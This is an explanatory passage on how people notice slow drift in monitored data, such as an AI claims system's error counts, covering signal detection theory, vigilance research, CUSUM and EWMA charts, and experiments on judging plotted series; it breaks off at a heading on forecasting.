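# How Well People Notice Slow Change in the Data They Monitor

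## What counts as slow change and how noticing it is measured

People who oversee a running process mostly watch numbers such as a temperature, a response time or an error count. These numbers change all the time, usually for unimportant reasons, and the overseer has to pick out the changes that matter. A slow worsening is especially hard to notice because no single reading reveals it. It is also likely to occur wherever an AI system does the work and people only watch the results.

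In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI system to settle routine claims. Every day staff re-check 1,000 settled claims and send the overseer only the number settled wrongly. For months this number averages 40 and falls between 34 and 46 on about two days in three. Then something starts to go wrong, and the average rises by one error a week. A count of 47 in the sixth week of the rise looks normal, because there were many such counts before the rise began. After half a year the average has reached 66, though no day's count stood out from those of the week before.

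The ordinary scatter from one day to the next is noise, usually measured by the standard deviation (sigma), which here is about 6 errors. A change that accumulates in small steps, like the extra error a week, is a drift, which engineers also call a ramp. If a botched software update had moved the average from 40 to 66 overnight and left it there, that would have been a step change. The drift is hard to notice because noise alone makes two neighbouring days differ by about seven errors, while the drift adds one in a week. If the drift sets off no alert as it grows, it is also silent degradation, meaning a loss of performance in an automated system that triggers no warning.

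Whether the drift ever becomes visible depends on what the overseer compares the weekly counts with. A fixed baseline is a reference level measured once, before any drift, and kept, in this case the 40 from the good months. The gap between the counts and this baseline widens by one error every week. A rolling baseline is repeatedly recomputed from recent data, for example as the mean of the past four weeks. That mean rises as fast as the counts but lags about two weeks behind, so the gap settles at about two errors, a third of sigma, however long the drift continues. An overseer who asks only whether today looks like the last few weeks is also using a rolling baseline, even without software.

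Successive counts may also resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. If a batch of badly scanned forms takes four days to clear, the count stays high for four days. Until it falls back, the rise looks like the start of a drift.

Machine-learning engineers divide the subject differently, using "concept drift" for any change in the statistical pattern a model works on, including sudden ones. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gives each drift a start and an end and calls the distance between them its width, which is zero for an abrupt drift. In a "gradual" drift, two patterns coexist for a time while a growing share of the data comes from the new one. In an "incremental" drift, a single pattern keeps evolving. The insurer's drift could be gradual, if a new type of claim that the system always gets wrong is becoming more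 common, or incremental, if the system is getting worse at handling all claims. The overseer's count rises by one a week in both cases. The framework concentrates on abrupt and gradual drift and leaves incremental drift aside, although the incremental kind is closest to what "drift" means in the insurer example. According to the paper, detecting a change in the link between inputs and right answers typically requires labelled data, which is why the insurer needs staff to re-check claims by hand.

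### Two reasons for missing a change

In an invented example, three overseers, Ana, Ben and Carl, each watch 200 twelve-week recordings replayed day by day. The error rate drifts upward from the first day in 100 of them, and nothing changes in the other 100. The overseers may stop a replay at any point and report a drift.

| | Hits (of 100 drifts) | Misses (of 100 drifts) | False alarms (of 100 without drift) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) | Average detection delay, hits only |
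|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 6 weeks |
| Ben | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 9 weeks |
| Carl | 50 | 50 | 31 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6 weeks |

A hit is a real drift that the overseer reports, and a false alarm is a report when nothing has changed. Ben and Carl each report 50 percent of the real drifts, so their hit rates alone would make them seem equally bad at the job. But Ben hardly ever raises a false alarm, while Carl raises one in nearly a third of the stretches without drift, so a good many of Carl's hits were probably luck.

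Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such data, puts this into two numbers. Each stretch leaves the observer with more or less evidence of a change. Because of noise, the stretches with a drift and those without form two overlapping heaps along the scale of evidence. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the middles of the heaps in units of their standard deviation, and so expresses how well the observer separates change from no change. The criterion is the amount of evidence the observer requires before saying "change". Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

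d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 2 percent becomes −2.05. This gives Ben a d′ of 2.05 and a c of about 1.0. A positive c means a preference for saying "no change". Ben tells the two kinds of stretch apart as well as Ana does, so telling him that false alarms do little harm will help him catch more drifts right away. The same advice would only make Carl report change more often, whether or not there was any. He needs a better chart, more training or more data.

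A missed change can therefore reflect low sensitivity or a strict criterion, and the hit rate alone can't show which. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a test that also uses false alarms. Lost sensitivity leads to fewer hits and more false alarms, while a stricter criterion reduces both. The test fails when false alarms are already close to zero, because they have no room to fall. False alarms are arguably normally this rare in a workplace, where people who raise them soon learn not to.

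Psychologists have argued for sixty years over why detection falls as a watch goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement that Norman Mackworth documented in 1948. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, recount that in 1963 Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lost sensitivity. Much later, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged creatures and included words for other creatures as lures, to draw more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they pooled all the responses, but when they compared only targets with lures, the fall vanished and the stricter criterion remained. Other researchers objected to their reasoning. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, again found changes in bias, lapses of attention and guessing,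 but none in sensitivity. In a September 2026 review of the field, *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still see no single account that covers the facts. Because decades of controlled experiments have not settled the question, a bare statement that an operator "failed to detect" something deserves some suspicion.

The last column of the table shows detection delay, the time between the start of a change and its report. Delay and false alarms trade off against each other. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a series whose mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 values, too little for anyone to see in the plot. A running total of the evidence crosses its alarm threshold 60 values after the shift. Halving the threshold causes a false alarm at value 112. This example is a single run with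 a step change, but the mathematics of how early a drift can be detected builds on the same trade-off. Ben's nine-week delay comes with keeping his false alarms to two. Carl matched Ana's six weeks, but he reports often, so he may have been early by chance.

When a change is a drift, a miss usually means that observation ended before anyone noticed it. The evidence keeps growing, so Ben might catch nearly all the drifts if the replays ran for 24 weeks, but by then the system would be making about 64 errors a day. A hit rate for slow change therefore means little without the deadline for reporting it. Some misses are also unavoidable, because the counts in the first week or two do not contain enough information for a person or a statistical method to detect the drift.

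### Four ways of failing to respond

When an overseer lets a drift continue, the usual explanation is that she did not notice it, and this can describe four quite different situations.

She may not have perceived the change, in which case she could only guess whether last month's counts were higher than the spring's. Or she may have perceived it but taken it for noise, probably due to the holidays. She may also know that the count is in the sixties but no longer find this remarkable, because it has been around there for weeks. Groups, too, come to accept departures from their own standards when earlier ones did no visible harm, which is called normalization of deviance. Finally, she may have noticed the rise and thought it serious but still not acted, perhaps because reporting it is unpleasant or because she assumes someone else has.

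In a simple yes/no record all four count as misses. Separating them takes particular kinds of study, and psychologists know best how to separate not perceiving from not reporting. Nartker and colleagues did this for inattentional blindness, the failure to report a plainly visible object while busy with something else. People judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer, and on one trial a red line appeared beside it. Afterwards 28.6 percent said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them that there had been a line and made them choose which side it was on. Of this group, 63.6 percent chose correctly, where guessing would give 50. In a later experiment some people were shown no extra object but were asked the same question about noticing one. About 7 percent of them reported an object anyway, against 71 percent of those who were shown one. These rates work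 out to a criterion of 0.45, which means that people leaned towards saying no, so part of the apparent blindness was reluctance to report an object.

Each person completed only one such trial, so the finding applies to the group and cannot show which individuals had seen something. A flash lasting a fifth of a second is also very different from slow change. But a study of drift can use the same method by requiring people to choose which of two months had more errors, regardless of what they said before, and by including records in which nothing changed.

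To find out whether people perceive a drift but dismiss it as noise, an experimenter has to ask them both to estimate the current level and to say whether the process has changed. Someone whose estimate has risen to 55 but who still answers "no change" has perceived the rise and dismissed it. Testing whether people have lost their sense of what is remarkable requires comparing them with newcomers. If newcomers who see only the first and last months find the last one alarming, and people who watched the whole series do not, then the watchers' standard for what is alarming has shifted.

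Noticing a change without acting on it is mainly studied in the field, and there are good studies from hospitals. On many wards, staff compute an early warning score from a patient's vital signs and have a protocol for when to call for help. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* reports that staff at one hospital had fully followed the protocol in only 12 of 144 serious adverse events, or 8 percent. Monitoring had been late in 81 percent of the cases, so in many of them staff may not have had the measurement in time to notice anything, rather than having noticed and been reluctant to act.

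Direct observation reveals more about why people don't act on a change. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, spent 55 hours watching wards at two hospital sites and found nurses who disputed the score itself and described clinical situations in which it failed. A nurse who distrusts a high score is closer to dismissing a change as noise than to avoiding a call for help. *Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a synthesis of eighteen studies from seven countries, also identifies institutional obstacles, with governance and the emergency team's response among its main themes. Such studies can show that people notice a change and don't act, and often why, but they are poorly suited to measuring how often this happens.

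### The frog, and four terms that people confuse

No experiment on a frog's response to heat could be evidence about people reading a chart, but popular writing tends to reduce all of this to a figure of speech about a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays to be cooked if the water warms slowly. Nineteenth-century physiologists tested this. Friedrich Goltz's intact frog struggled to get out at 25 °C, while Heinzmann and Fratscher, who heated the water far more slowly, reported frogs that stayed put. Biologists now reject the story, and *Heat-Induced Hatching* cites work in which well-hydrated young bullfrogs chose to leave at a temperature that did not depend on the rate of warming.

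Four technical terms are also often confused. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something met repeatedly without consequence, as when the overseer stops opening an amber notice that has come every morning for a year. Schmid, Wilson and Rankin (2015), in *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function*, class it as a basic form of learning and exclude cases caused by sensory adaptation or muscle fatigue. In sensory adaptation, the senses themselves respond less to a constant stimulus, as eyes do after a few minutes in bright light. It matters little for someone reading a printed number.

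A shifting baseline occurs when a person's or group's idea of normal changes along with the conditions they use it to judge. An overseer hired in the twentieth week assumes that 60 errors a day is normal because they never saw the earlier figures, not because they gradually got used to the change. *Shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2018) describes the same effect across generations in ecology.

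The vigilance decrement, by contrast, is a decline in detection over time spent watching. Its classic experiments use brief targets, which an observer misses if their attention lapses. A drift stays on the screen and grows, so an overseer who is inattentive for an afternoon loses very little.

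## How soon a drift could be detected at best

Evidence for a drift builds up over time, and statistical theory can be used to calculate how much there is on any given day. This gives a standard for judging how quickly people detect the drift. An overseer who reports a drift on day 40 has done well if the best method available to her would have needed 35 days, but badly if it would have needed ten.

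In this example, a process produces one reading a day. Up to day 0, the readings are independent and normally distributed around a constant baseline, with standard deviation sigma. From day 1, the mean rises by 0.05 sigma a day, so on day n it is 0.05n sigma above the baseline. For the insurer, whose sigma is 6 errors, the mean would rise by 0.3 errors a day, or about two a week, which is twice the rate assumed earlier.

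### Single readings against accumulated evidence

The simplest alarm goes off when a single reading is more than 3 sigma above the baseline. With no drift, this happens on about one day in 740. On day n of the drift, the probability is the area under the normal curve above 3 − 0.05n, which is 0.6 percent on day 10, 2.3 percent on day 20 and 6.7 percent on day 30. The chance that the alarm has gone off at least once is one minus the product of the daily chances that it does not go off. This chance is 16 percent by day 20, passes 50 percent on day 31 and reaches 54 percent on day 32. By then the insurer's average has risen by more than nine errors.

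Published calculations agree. Sven Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* reproduces results that Aerne, Champ and Rigdon obtained in 1991 for a limit of 3.069 sigma in either direction. The average wait was 36.0 readings for a drift of 0.042 sigma per reading and 29.2 for a drift of 0.056. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon also added a rule that a person could apply by eye, an alarm when four of the last five readings are moderately high, and adjusted the limits to offset the added risk of false alarms. This cut the waits to 27.9 and 22.9 readings.

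Even that rule ignores most of the data. To use all of it, an analyst who knows the baseline and the day the drift began can multiply each reading's distance from the baseline by its day number and add up the results, so that later readings, where the drift is larger, count for more. The drift raises this total by drift × (1² + 2² + … + n²). The noise in the total has a standard deviation of sigma × √(1² + 2² + … + n²). Dividing one by the other gives the sensitivity:

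d′ = (drift/sigma) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²) ≈ (drift/sigma) × √(n³/3)

For a drift of 0.05 sigma per day, the approximation gives 2.98 on day 22 and the exact sum gives 3.08. An alarm set at 3 therefore has about an even chance of going off that day. If there were no drift, a single test would set it off once in 740 times. No other test that uses the same information and has the same false-alarm rate is more likely to detect the drift on day 22.

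Evidence grows with the cube of time, so half of the evidence available on any day comes from the last fifth of the drift so far, or the last five days out of 22. Halving the rate of drift makes the wait only 1.6 times as long. For the insurer's original drift of one error a week, d′ reaches 3 on day 36, at the start of the sixth week, when the average has risen from 40 to about 45. The count of 47 that looked normal that week, combined with the previous five weeks of counts, was about enough evidence to reveal the drift.

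### The value of a baseline

An overseer who takes over on day 1 and has no earlier records must estimate both the level and the slope from data that are already drifting. The 3 in the formula then becomes 12. To see why, split the evidence into two parts:

n³/3 = n³/4 + n³/12

The first part of the evidence comes from the readings being higher on average than the baseline, and the second from their rising during the period. The first part makes up three-quarters of the evidence and is lost without a baseline. Sensitivity then reaches 2.99 on day 35 and 3.12 on day 36, so the missing baseline delays detection by about two weeks.

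The baseline does not have to be known perfectly. If someone recorded m days of normal data before the drift, the sum of squares in the formula shrinks by (1 + 2 + … + n)²/(n + m). With 30 such days, d′ reaches 3 on day 25, which recovers ten of the thirteen days lost when there are no earlier data.

Environmental scientists face the harder version of the problem because they often have no record from before the change. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for the years of monthly data needed to find a linear trend with 90 percent probability:

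n* = [3.3 × (sigma/trend) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

Here φ is the autocorrelation from one month to the next. The 12 cancels only because time is in years and each year has twelve readings. Their criterion gives 37 days for the daily example without autocorrelation, close to the 35 above.

Autocorrelation delays detection considerably. In one example from Weatherhead and her co-authors, a trend of 5 percent per decade with monthly noise of 10 percent takes 16.3 years to detect if the readings are independent and 23.4 years if φ is 0.5. The same factor of 1.44 would move detection from day 35 to about day 51. An analyst who ignores the autocorrelation will also find trends that are not there. According to the same paper, a sudden shift in level, such as one caused by a change of instrument, can lengthen the wait by half or more. The insurer would have this problem if, midway through the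 drift, it changed how staff re-check claims.

A short record without a trend is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. After two weeks without a baseline, a drift has to be about 0.2 sigma a day, four times the one in the example, for d′ to reach 3. Patricio (2025) calculated a similar threshold in *The Rhythm of Aging*, which examines whether the pace at which people age has changed between generations. He found no sustained trend in 12 countries, but the smallest trend his data could have revealed was between 0.76 and 2.67 percent per cohort, so a smaller one could exist undetected.

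The opposite difficulty arises when the normal level was never fixed. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) replaces the known baseline with a ceiling and treats any process whose mean stays at or below it as normal. How fast a change can be detected then depends on how far the new data lie from the closest pattern the ceiling allows. An insurer that tolerated an average of up to 43 errors a day would have to treat the first ten days of the example drift as normal.

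### Comparing today with last week

A rolling baseline lags behind a steady drift by a constant amount, as the insurer's four-week mean did. If the overseer compares each reading with the mean of the previous seven days, the midpoint of that window is four days back, so the expected gap stays at 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 sigma. In general, a window of w days gives an expected gap of daily drift × (w + 1)/2.

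The noise in this comparison is slightly larger than sigma because the weekly mean is noisy too. An alarm set at three times that noise would go off on about one day in 740 without the drift and one day in 410 with it. After 410 days, the process would have drifted more than 20 sigma.

The table gives the expected size of the change in each comparison, divided by the noise in that comparison.

| Day | Single reading, fixed baseline | All readings, known baseline | All readings, level and slope estimated | Today against the past 7 days |
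|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 14 | 0.70 | 1.59 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 22 | 1.10 | 3.08 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| 35 | 1.75 | 6.11 | 2.99 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 13.6 | 6.71 | 0.19 |

A rolling baseline can still work if it lags far enough behind. Comparing the mean of the latest seven days with the mean of the seven days a month earlier gives a gap of 1.5 sigma and a ratio of 2.8. This gap also stays constant, but it is large enough to detect. The usual comparison with last week works poorly because the reference period is right next to the data being checked.

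Comparing neighbouring windows is common and makes sense for sudden changes. In *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*, Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020) test the most recent cases of a business process against the cases just before them. They treat a gradual drift as the period between two sudden drifts, which is a poor fit for a steady slide because it may have no sudden change at either end. They adjust the window size as the data arrive, because noise causes false alarms when the window is small, and a large window can hide a drift by containing all of it.

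### The CUSUM chart

The calculation that reached day 22 required the drift's starting day, which an overseer does not have. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a chart that manages without it, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. For detecting a rise it keeps one running total:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

Each day the user takes the new reading x(t), subtracts the baseline and a small allowance k, and adds the remainder to yesterday's total. If the total falls below zero, the user resets it to zero. When the total exceeds a threshold h, the alarm sounds.

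The allowance lowers the total on ordinary days, so the total is usually near zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says the best allowance, k, for detecting a step change is half the size of that step. He explains that the total resets at zero because a negative total shows only that recent data look normal, which doesn't help detect a rise. Without the reset, a good spring would push the total below zero, and a bad summer would first have to make up that deficit before the rise could be detected.

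*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives k = sigma/2 and h = 4 sigma as frequent choices. For the insurer, k is then 3 errors and h is 24. The counts below are invented. Their true average rises by 0.3 a day, and the total was zero on day 13.

| Day | Errors | Errors − 40 − 3 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 41 | −2 | 0 |
| 15 | 49 | +6 | 6 |
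| 16 | 44 | +1 | 7 |
| 17 | 38 | −5 | 2 |
| 18 | 52 | +9 | 11 |
| 19 | 47 | +4 | 15 |
| 20 | 41 | −2 | 13 |
| 21 | 50 | +7 | 20 |
| 22 | 48 | +5 | 25 |
| 23 | 49 | +6 | 31 |

The total passes 24 on day 22. The highest count is only 2 sigma above the baseline, well below 58, the 3-sigma limit for single readings. The last count is the same as the count eight days earlier, so someone comparing just those two days would see no change.

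Raising h to 5 sigma, or 30 errors, would have delayed this alarm by one day but, by a standard approximation, increased the average time between false alarms from about 340 days to about 940. This trade-off is favourable because false alarms become exponentially rarer as h rises, while the delay grows only in proportion, but it is much less favourable for small steps. *xcusum.ad*, a page from the manual of Knoth's software, gives figures from 1986 for a chart with the usual settings that watches for both rises and falls. The chart has a false alarm about every 163 readings and detects a step of one sigma after 7.7 readings on average, but a step of a quarter of a sigma takes 71.6.

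Such averages are a better guide than the single runs often plotted in textbooks and papers. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) shows a CUSUM chart detecting a step of a tenth of a sigma after 51 readings, close to the 60 in the example from Xie and colleagues. For a step, d′ is its size in sigmas times the square root of the number of readings, which is only 0.7 here. Detecting the step this early takes some luck, or a threshold low enough to cause frequent false alarms.

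Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces average detection times for steady drifts that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009. They compared three charts with k at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 sigma, each with about 1,730 readings between false alarms. When the drift was 0.05 sigma per reading, the charts took an average of 22.6, 21.6 and 22.7 readings to detect it, so the choice of k hardly mattered. It mattered more for a very slow drift of 0.001 sigma per reading, which took an average of 231, 275 and 317 readings to detect.

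A chart that doesn't use the drift's starting day needs about 22 readings to detect it, about the same as the earlier calculation that did use the starting day. The match is partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure was for a single test on one day, whereas the chart can signal on any day and sometimes does so early because of a chance run of high readings. Still, the two figures make about three weeks a fair standard for anyone with a fixed baseline and independent daily readings.

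There is also a theoretical limit to how much sooner a better chart could detect a change. For a known step in independent data, no method with the same false-alarm rate as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case average delay. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended the theory to changes that keep developing after they start. They add up the expected evidence from each reading, which for normal data is half the square of the mean's distance from the baseline in sigmas. As false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches the time this sum takes to reach the logarithm of the average time between false alarms.

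For the example drift and 1,730 readings between false alarms, the formula gives day 26. Real charts take about 22 days, so the formula is too rough to serve as a limit at ordinary false-alarm rates. It is more useful for showing how the delay scales. With a steady drift the sum grows as the cube of time, so making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay by only about 9 percent. An organisation worried about false alarms can therefore set a fairly strict threshold without adding much delay, provided the chart uses accumulated evidence.

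To detect a slow drift, a chart also has to keep its baseline fixed. Machine-learning engineers know Page's method as the Page-Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) reports that they set the baseline differently from quality engineers and hardly discuss the ordinary variation of the process, and that some of their methods use only a window of recent observations. A common version of the Page-Hinkley test uses the mean of all readings so far as its baseline, so an upward drift gradually raises the baseline too. Any chart also covers only the number someone chose to plot.

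### An observer whose expectations follow the data

People rarely compute a running total in their heads. A simple model of what they might do instead is the delta rule, by which a learner moves their expectation a fraction a of the way towards each new value:

new expectation = old expectation + a × (reading − old expectation)

The term in brackets is the surprise. If a = 0.2 and an overseer expects 40 errors but sees 50, the surprise is 10 and the overseer expects 42 errors the next day.

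Now let the readings rise steadily, and leave out the noise. Each day the overseer makes up a fraction a of yesterday's surprise, while the process adds one more day of drift:

today's surprise = (1 − a) × yesterday's surprise + drift

The surprise stops growing when these two effects balance, at a value of drift/a. In the example, this is 0.05/0.2, or 0.25 sigma. The surprise starts at zero, reaches 0.05 sigma on day 1, 0.17 on day 5 and 0.22 on day 10, and barely changes after that. The expectation then lags the process by a constant 1/a days, which is five days here.

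Noise hides a surprise of this size almost completely, because only about 59 percent of the readings would be higher than expected, instead of 50 percent. If the overseer reacts only to surprises of at least 3 sigma, and the drift is slower than 3a sigma per day (0.6 sigma per day when a = 0.2), the average surprise will stay below that threshold however far the drift goes.

In the model, the same total change can be startling or go unnoticed depending on its speed. An overnight rise of 3 sigma gives a surprise of 3 sigma on the first day and 2.4 on the second, and the surprise falls below 1 on the sixth. The same rise spread over 60 days never gives an average surprise above 0.25. The overseer ends up expecting roughly the same level in both cases, but is likely to have asked what happened only after the overnight rise.

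Smoothed data still contain evidence of a drift. Engineers use the same updating formula in the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, and JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts* explains that it gives past readings exponentially decreasing weights. The chart compares the smoothed value with a fixed limit, whereas the delta-rule observer compares each new reading with the smoothed value. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* lists an average wait of 21.8 readings at a drift of 0.05 sigma for a chart with a weight of 0.242, close to the overseer's 0.2, and 500 readings between false alarms. So an overseer who wrote down her expectation every Monday and compared it with the one from January would have most of what she needs to detect a drift, because the difference between the two is exactly the sum of her surprises since January multiplied by a.

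The conclusion that surprise stays small assumes that the learner has a constant a, judges each surprise separately, keeps no memory of earlier expectations and does not learn the slope. Someone who did learn the slope would eventually feel no surprise under a steady drift, but would know that the process was rising. The conclusion also depends heavily on the value of a. Long experience of a stable process might reduce a to 0.02, in which case surprise would approach 2.5 sigma, getting halfway there in about 34 days. Simulator experiments are needed to find out whether people learn about an automated system in this way, and with what a.

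## Experiments in which people judge plotted data

The observer in the delta-rule model misses a drift because they remember only their latest expectation. Someone looking at a chart of the whole series can see every earlier value, so experiments with plotted data show how well people detect change when they don't have to rely on memory. Participants in these experiments often report changes that are not there, which does not fit the simple idea that people miss change. Most of the experiments used step changes, which makes them weaker evidence about drift.

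### Looking for a step in a noisy series

In *Change detection under autocorrelation*, Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012) asked 50 people to play trainee flood engineers. Each person saw 60 graphs, each showing the water level at a different location over 50 hours, and said whether the level had risen persistently or only fluctuated. They knew that half the locations had a persistent rise and that it could begin only between hours 11 and 40. The level rose in a single step rather than gradually, and the step was large, averaging 8 units against random hourly noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2.

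The researchers varied the autocorrelation of the noise. The last column shows the criterion, calculated with the usual formula from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Autocorrelation | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 6% | 2.06 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 76% | 11% | 1.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 77% | 24% | 1.48 | −0.02 |

When readings are autocorrelated, a random rise persists, like the one from the insurer's badly scanned forms, and can be mistaken for a new level. At an autocorrelation of 0.8, the readings also vary more, with a standard deviation of 3.7 instead of 2.2, so a step of the same size is harder to see.

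Speekenbrink and his co-authors conclude that people relaxed their criterion because the task had become harder. But the same figures would appear if people never changed their standard and chance simply produced larger apparent steps for them to judge. The modelling in the same paper points that way. It compares three accounts of how people decide:

- They fit a step to the graph by eye, placing it where it leaves the least scatter, and say "change" if the step is large compared with that scatter.
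- They look for the largest jump between two neighbouring points.
- They weigh the evidence as a Bayesian statistician would, allowing for autocorrelation.

The rule of fitting a step by eye best described the judgments of 47 of the 50 people, and of 61 of the 70 students in a second experiment. The Bayesian account best described the other twelve, and none were best described by the rule of looking for the largest jump. Someone who fits a step by eye ignores autocorrelation, so they will raise more false alarms as it increases, even if their threshold stays the same. The participants may also have given little weight to the scatter, since a version of the rule without it fitted just as well, but the scatter differed little between the graphs.

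A person who fits a step by eye should be able to detect a steady upward drift, because a drift across the whole chart makes the second half higher on average than the first, by half the total rise. They should therefore report a drift once it has risen about twice as far as a step they would report, though the experiment did not test this prediction. A person who looked only for big jumps between neighbouring points would almost never notice the drift. Speekenbrink and his colleagues expect people to use cruder strategies when values arrive one at a time and they have to rely on memory.

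The Bayesian model also served as a benchmark for people's performance. On the series from both experiments, the model had a hit rate of 92.3 percent and a false alarm rate of 15.8 percent, while people averaged about 73 percent and 11 percent. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.4 for the model and about 1.9 for people. People missed more rises than the model partly because they were less sensitive to them and partly because they needed more evidence before saying "change".

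Even the model made many false alarms, typically by finding a small rise late in the series. Half of the rises it wrongly reported were smaller than about 2.3 units, and half began after hour 33. A real drift in its first weeks also appears as a small rise at the end of the chart, so an overseer has to judge a kind of pattern that is hard to judge even with a good statistical method.

In the second experiment, each value depended on the two before it. Hit rates stayed between 68 and 74 percent. False alarms ranged from 3 to 14 percent and were highest when both dependencies were positive. In both experiments, people were more confident when they were right and less confident when autocorrelation was high, so they had some sense of how hard a graph was to judge. They received no feedback, so the experiments don't show whether training would have helped.

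### Charts with a marked intervention

Psychologists treating a single patient often plot a symptom before and after treatment starts and judge by eye whether it changed. In *Visual analysis of single-case time series*, Matyas and Greenwood (1990) had 37 students in a postgraduate course on single-case designs judge 27 artificial charts, with autocorrelations of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Depending on the kind of chart, the students reported a non-existent effect 16 to 84 percent of the time, but missed a real one at most 22 percent of the time. These results contradicted a common assumption that the method was cautious because only large effects would be visible.

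The figure of 84 percent is too high to take at face value. Bishara, Peller and Galuska (2021) list several weaknesses of the experiment in *Misjudgment of interrupted time-series graphs due to serial dependence*. The students could not say how sure they were, and only one of their five possible answers meant "no effect". Each condition was represented by a single chart, and the chart behind the 84 percent also gives a misleading result on a common statistical test. The equation used to generate the charts produced a real average difference between the two periods whenever there was autocorrelation, even where the treatment was supposed to do nothing.

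Bishara and his co-authors corrected all four and ran the experiment again with 50 adults recruited online and 46 graduate students, nearly all of whom had taken a course on single-subject designs. Each graph showed ten daily counts of a child's aggression before a move to a new classroom and ten after, and participants judged whether the move had affected the aggression. A real effect was a step of one sigma. Participants practised on 40 graphs with feedback, then judged 80 without it, and earned more money for better judgments.

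The adults saw an effect in 33 percent of the graphs that had none. When such graphs had a modest autocorrelation of 0.3, they saw an effect in 49 percent and were "definitely" sure of it in 20 percent. A statistical test that allows for autocorrelation gave false alarms on 10 percent of the same graphs, with or without autocorrelation. The graduate students' results were similar. They had expected to judge 80 percent of the graphs correctly, but judged 69 percent correctly.

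Part of this weakness comes from the data. Bishara and his colleagues measured how well people separated the two kinds of graph by estimating the chance that a graph with an effect gets a more confident "effect" answer than a graph without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The adults scored 0.75 without autocorrelation and 0.67 with it. Calculating the difference between the average of the first ten points and the average of the last ten would score about 0.89 and 0.79. Autocorrelation therefore lowers the calculation's score about as much as it lowers people's. But people scored more than 0.1 below the calculation in both conditions, which suggests that they average ten scattered points rather badly by eye.

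People also carry expectations from one chart to the next. In a later experiment at the College of Charleston, 91 undergraduates judged whether each of three invented drugs had raised patients' cholesterol. For each drug, they saw 18 graphs with feedback and then 108 without. The drug had really raised cholesterol in 16, 9 or 2 of the first 18 graphs, and always in half of the later 108. Students who had started with many real increases went on reporting increases too readily, and those who had started with two became reluctant to report any. This difference lasted through all 108 graphs. Students' ability to tell graphs with a real increase from graphs without one hardly changed.

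The high false-alarm rates may not fully apply outside the laboratory. In the flood and classroom experiments, half of the series contained a change, and anyone who knows or learns this is right to report changes often. Someone who oversees a reliable process has seen months of charts with nothing wrong in them and has learned to expect few changes. They will probably raise fewer false alarms than the volunteers and miss more real changes, even if they read graphs just as well. If they reported changes as readily as the volunteers, few of their reports would be correct. With a real change in one chart out of 50, the flood engineers' best rates, 72 percent hits and 6 percent false alarms, would make about four in five reports false.

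Making people choose is one way to remove this readiness from the measurement. Fudolig, Robinson and Vanderplas (2025), in *Can You See The Change?*, showed viewers a panel of scatter plots, only one of which contained a vertical shift, and asked which looked most different. An earlier abstract of the work, Graphics Working Group's *Can You See The Change?* (2023), reports 210 participants. Viewers found larger shifts more easily, as did conventional change-point algorithms, and did worse when the data were more variable. The shift's direction and its position in the series mattered only when the shift was small relative to the noise. Viewers' confidence was associated with their accuracy when the shift was clear, so confidence is probably a poor guide to faint changes, where an overseer would most need one.

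All of these experiments used steps rather than drifts, which have no single moment of change, and the before-and-after charts even marked when a change might have happened.

### Forecasts that flatten or exaggerate a trend

Forecasting experiments come closer to testing whether people notice drift, because many use lines that rise or fall steadily. However, participants only predict where the line will go next, and a forecast does not show whether they would have raised an alarm.

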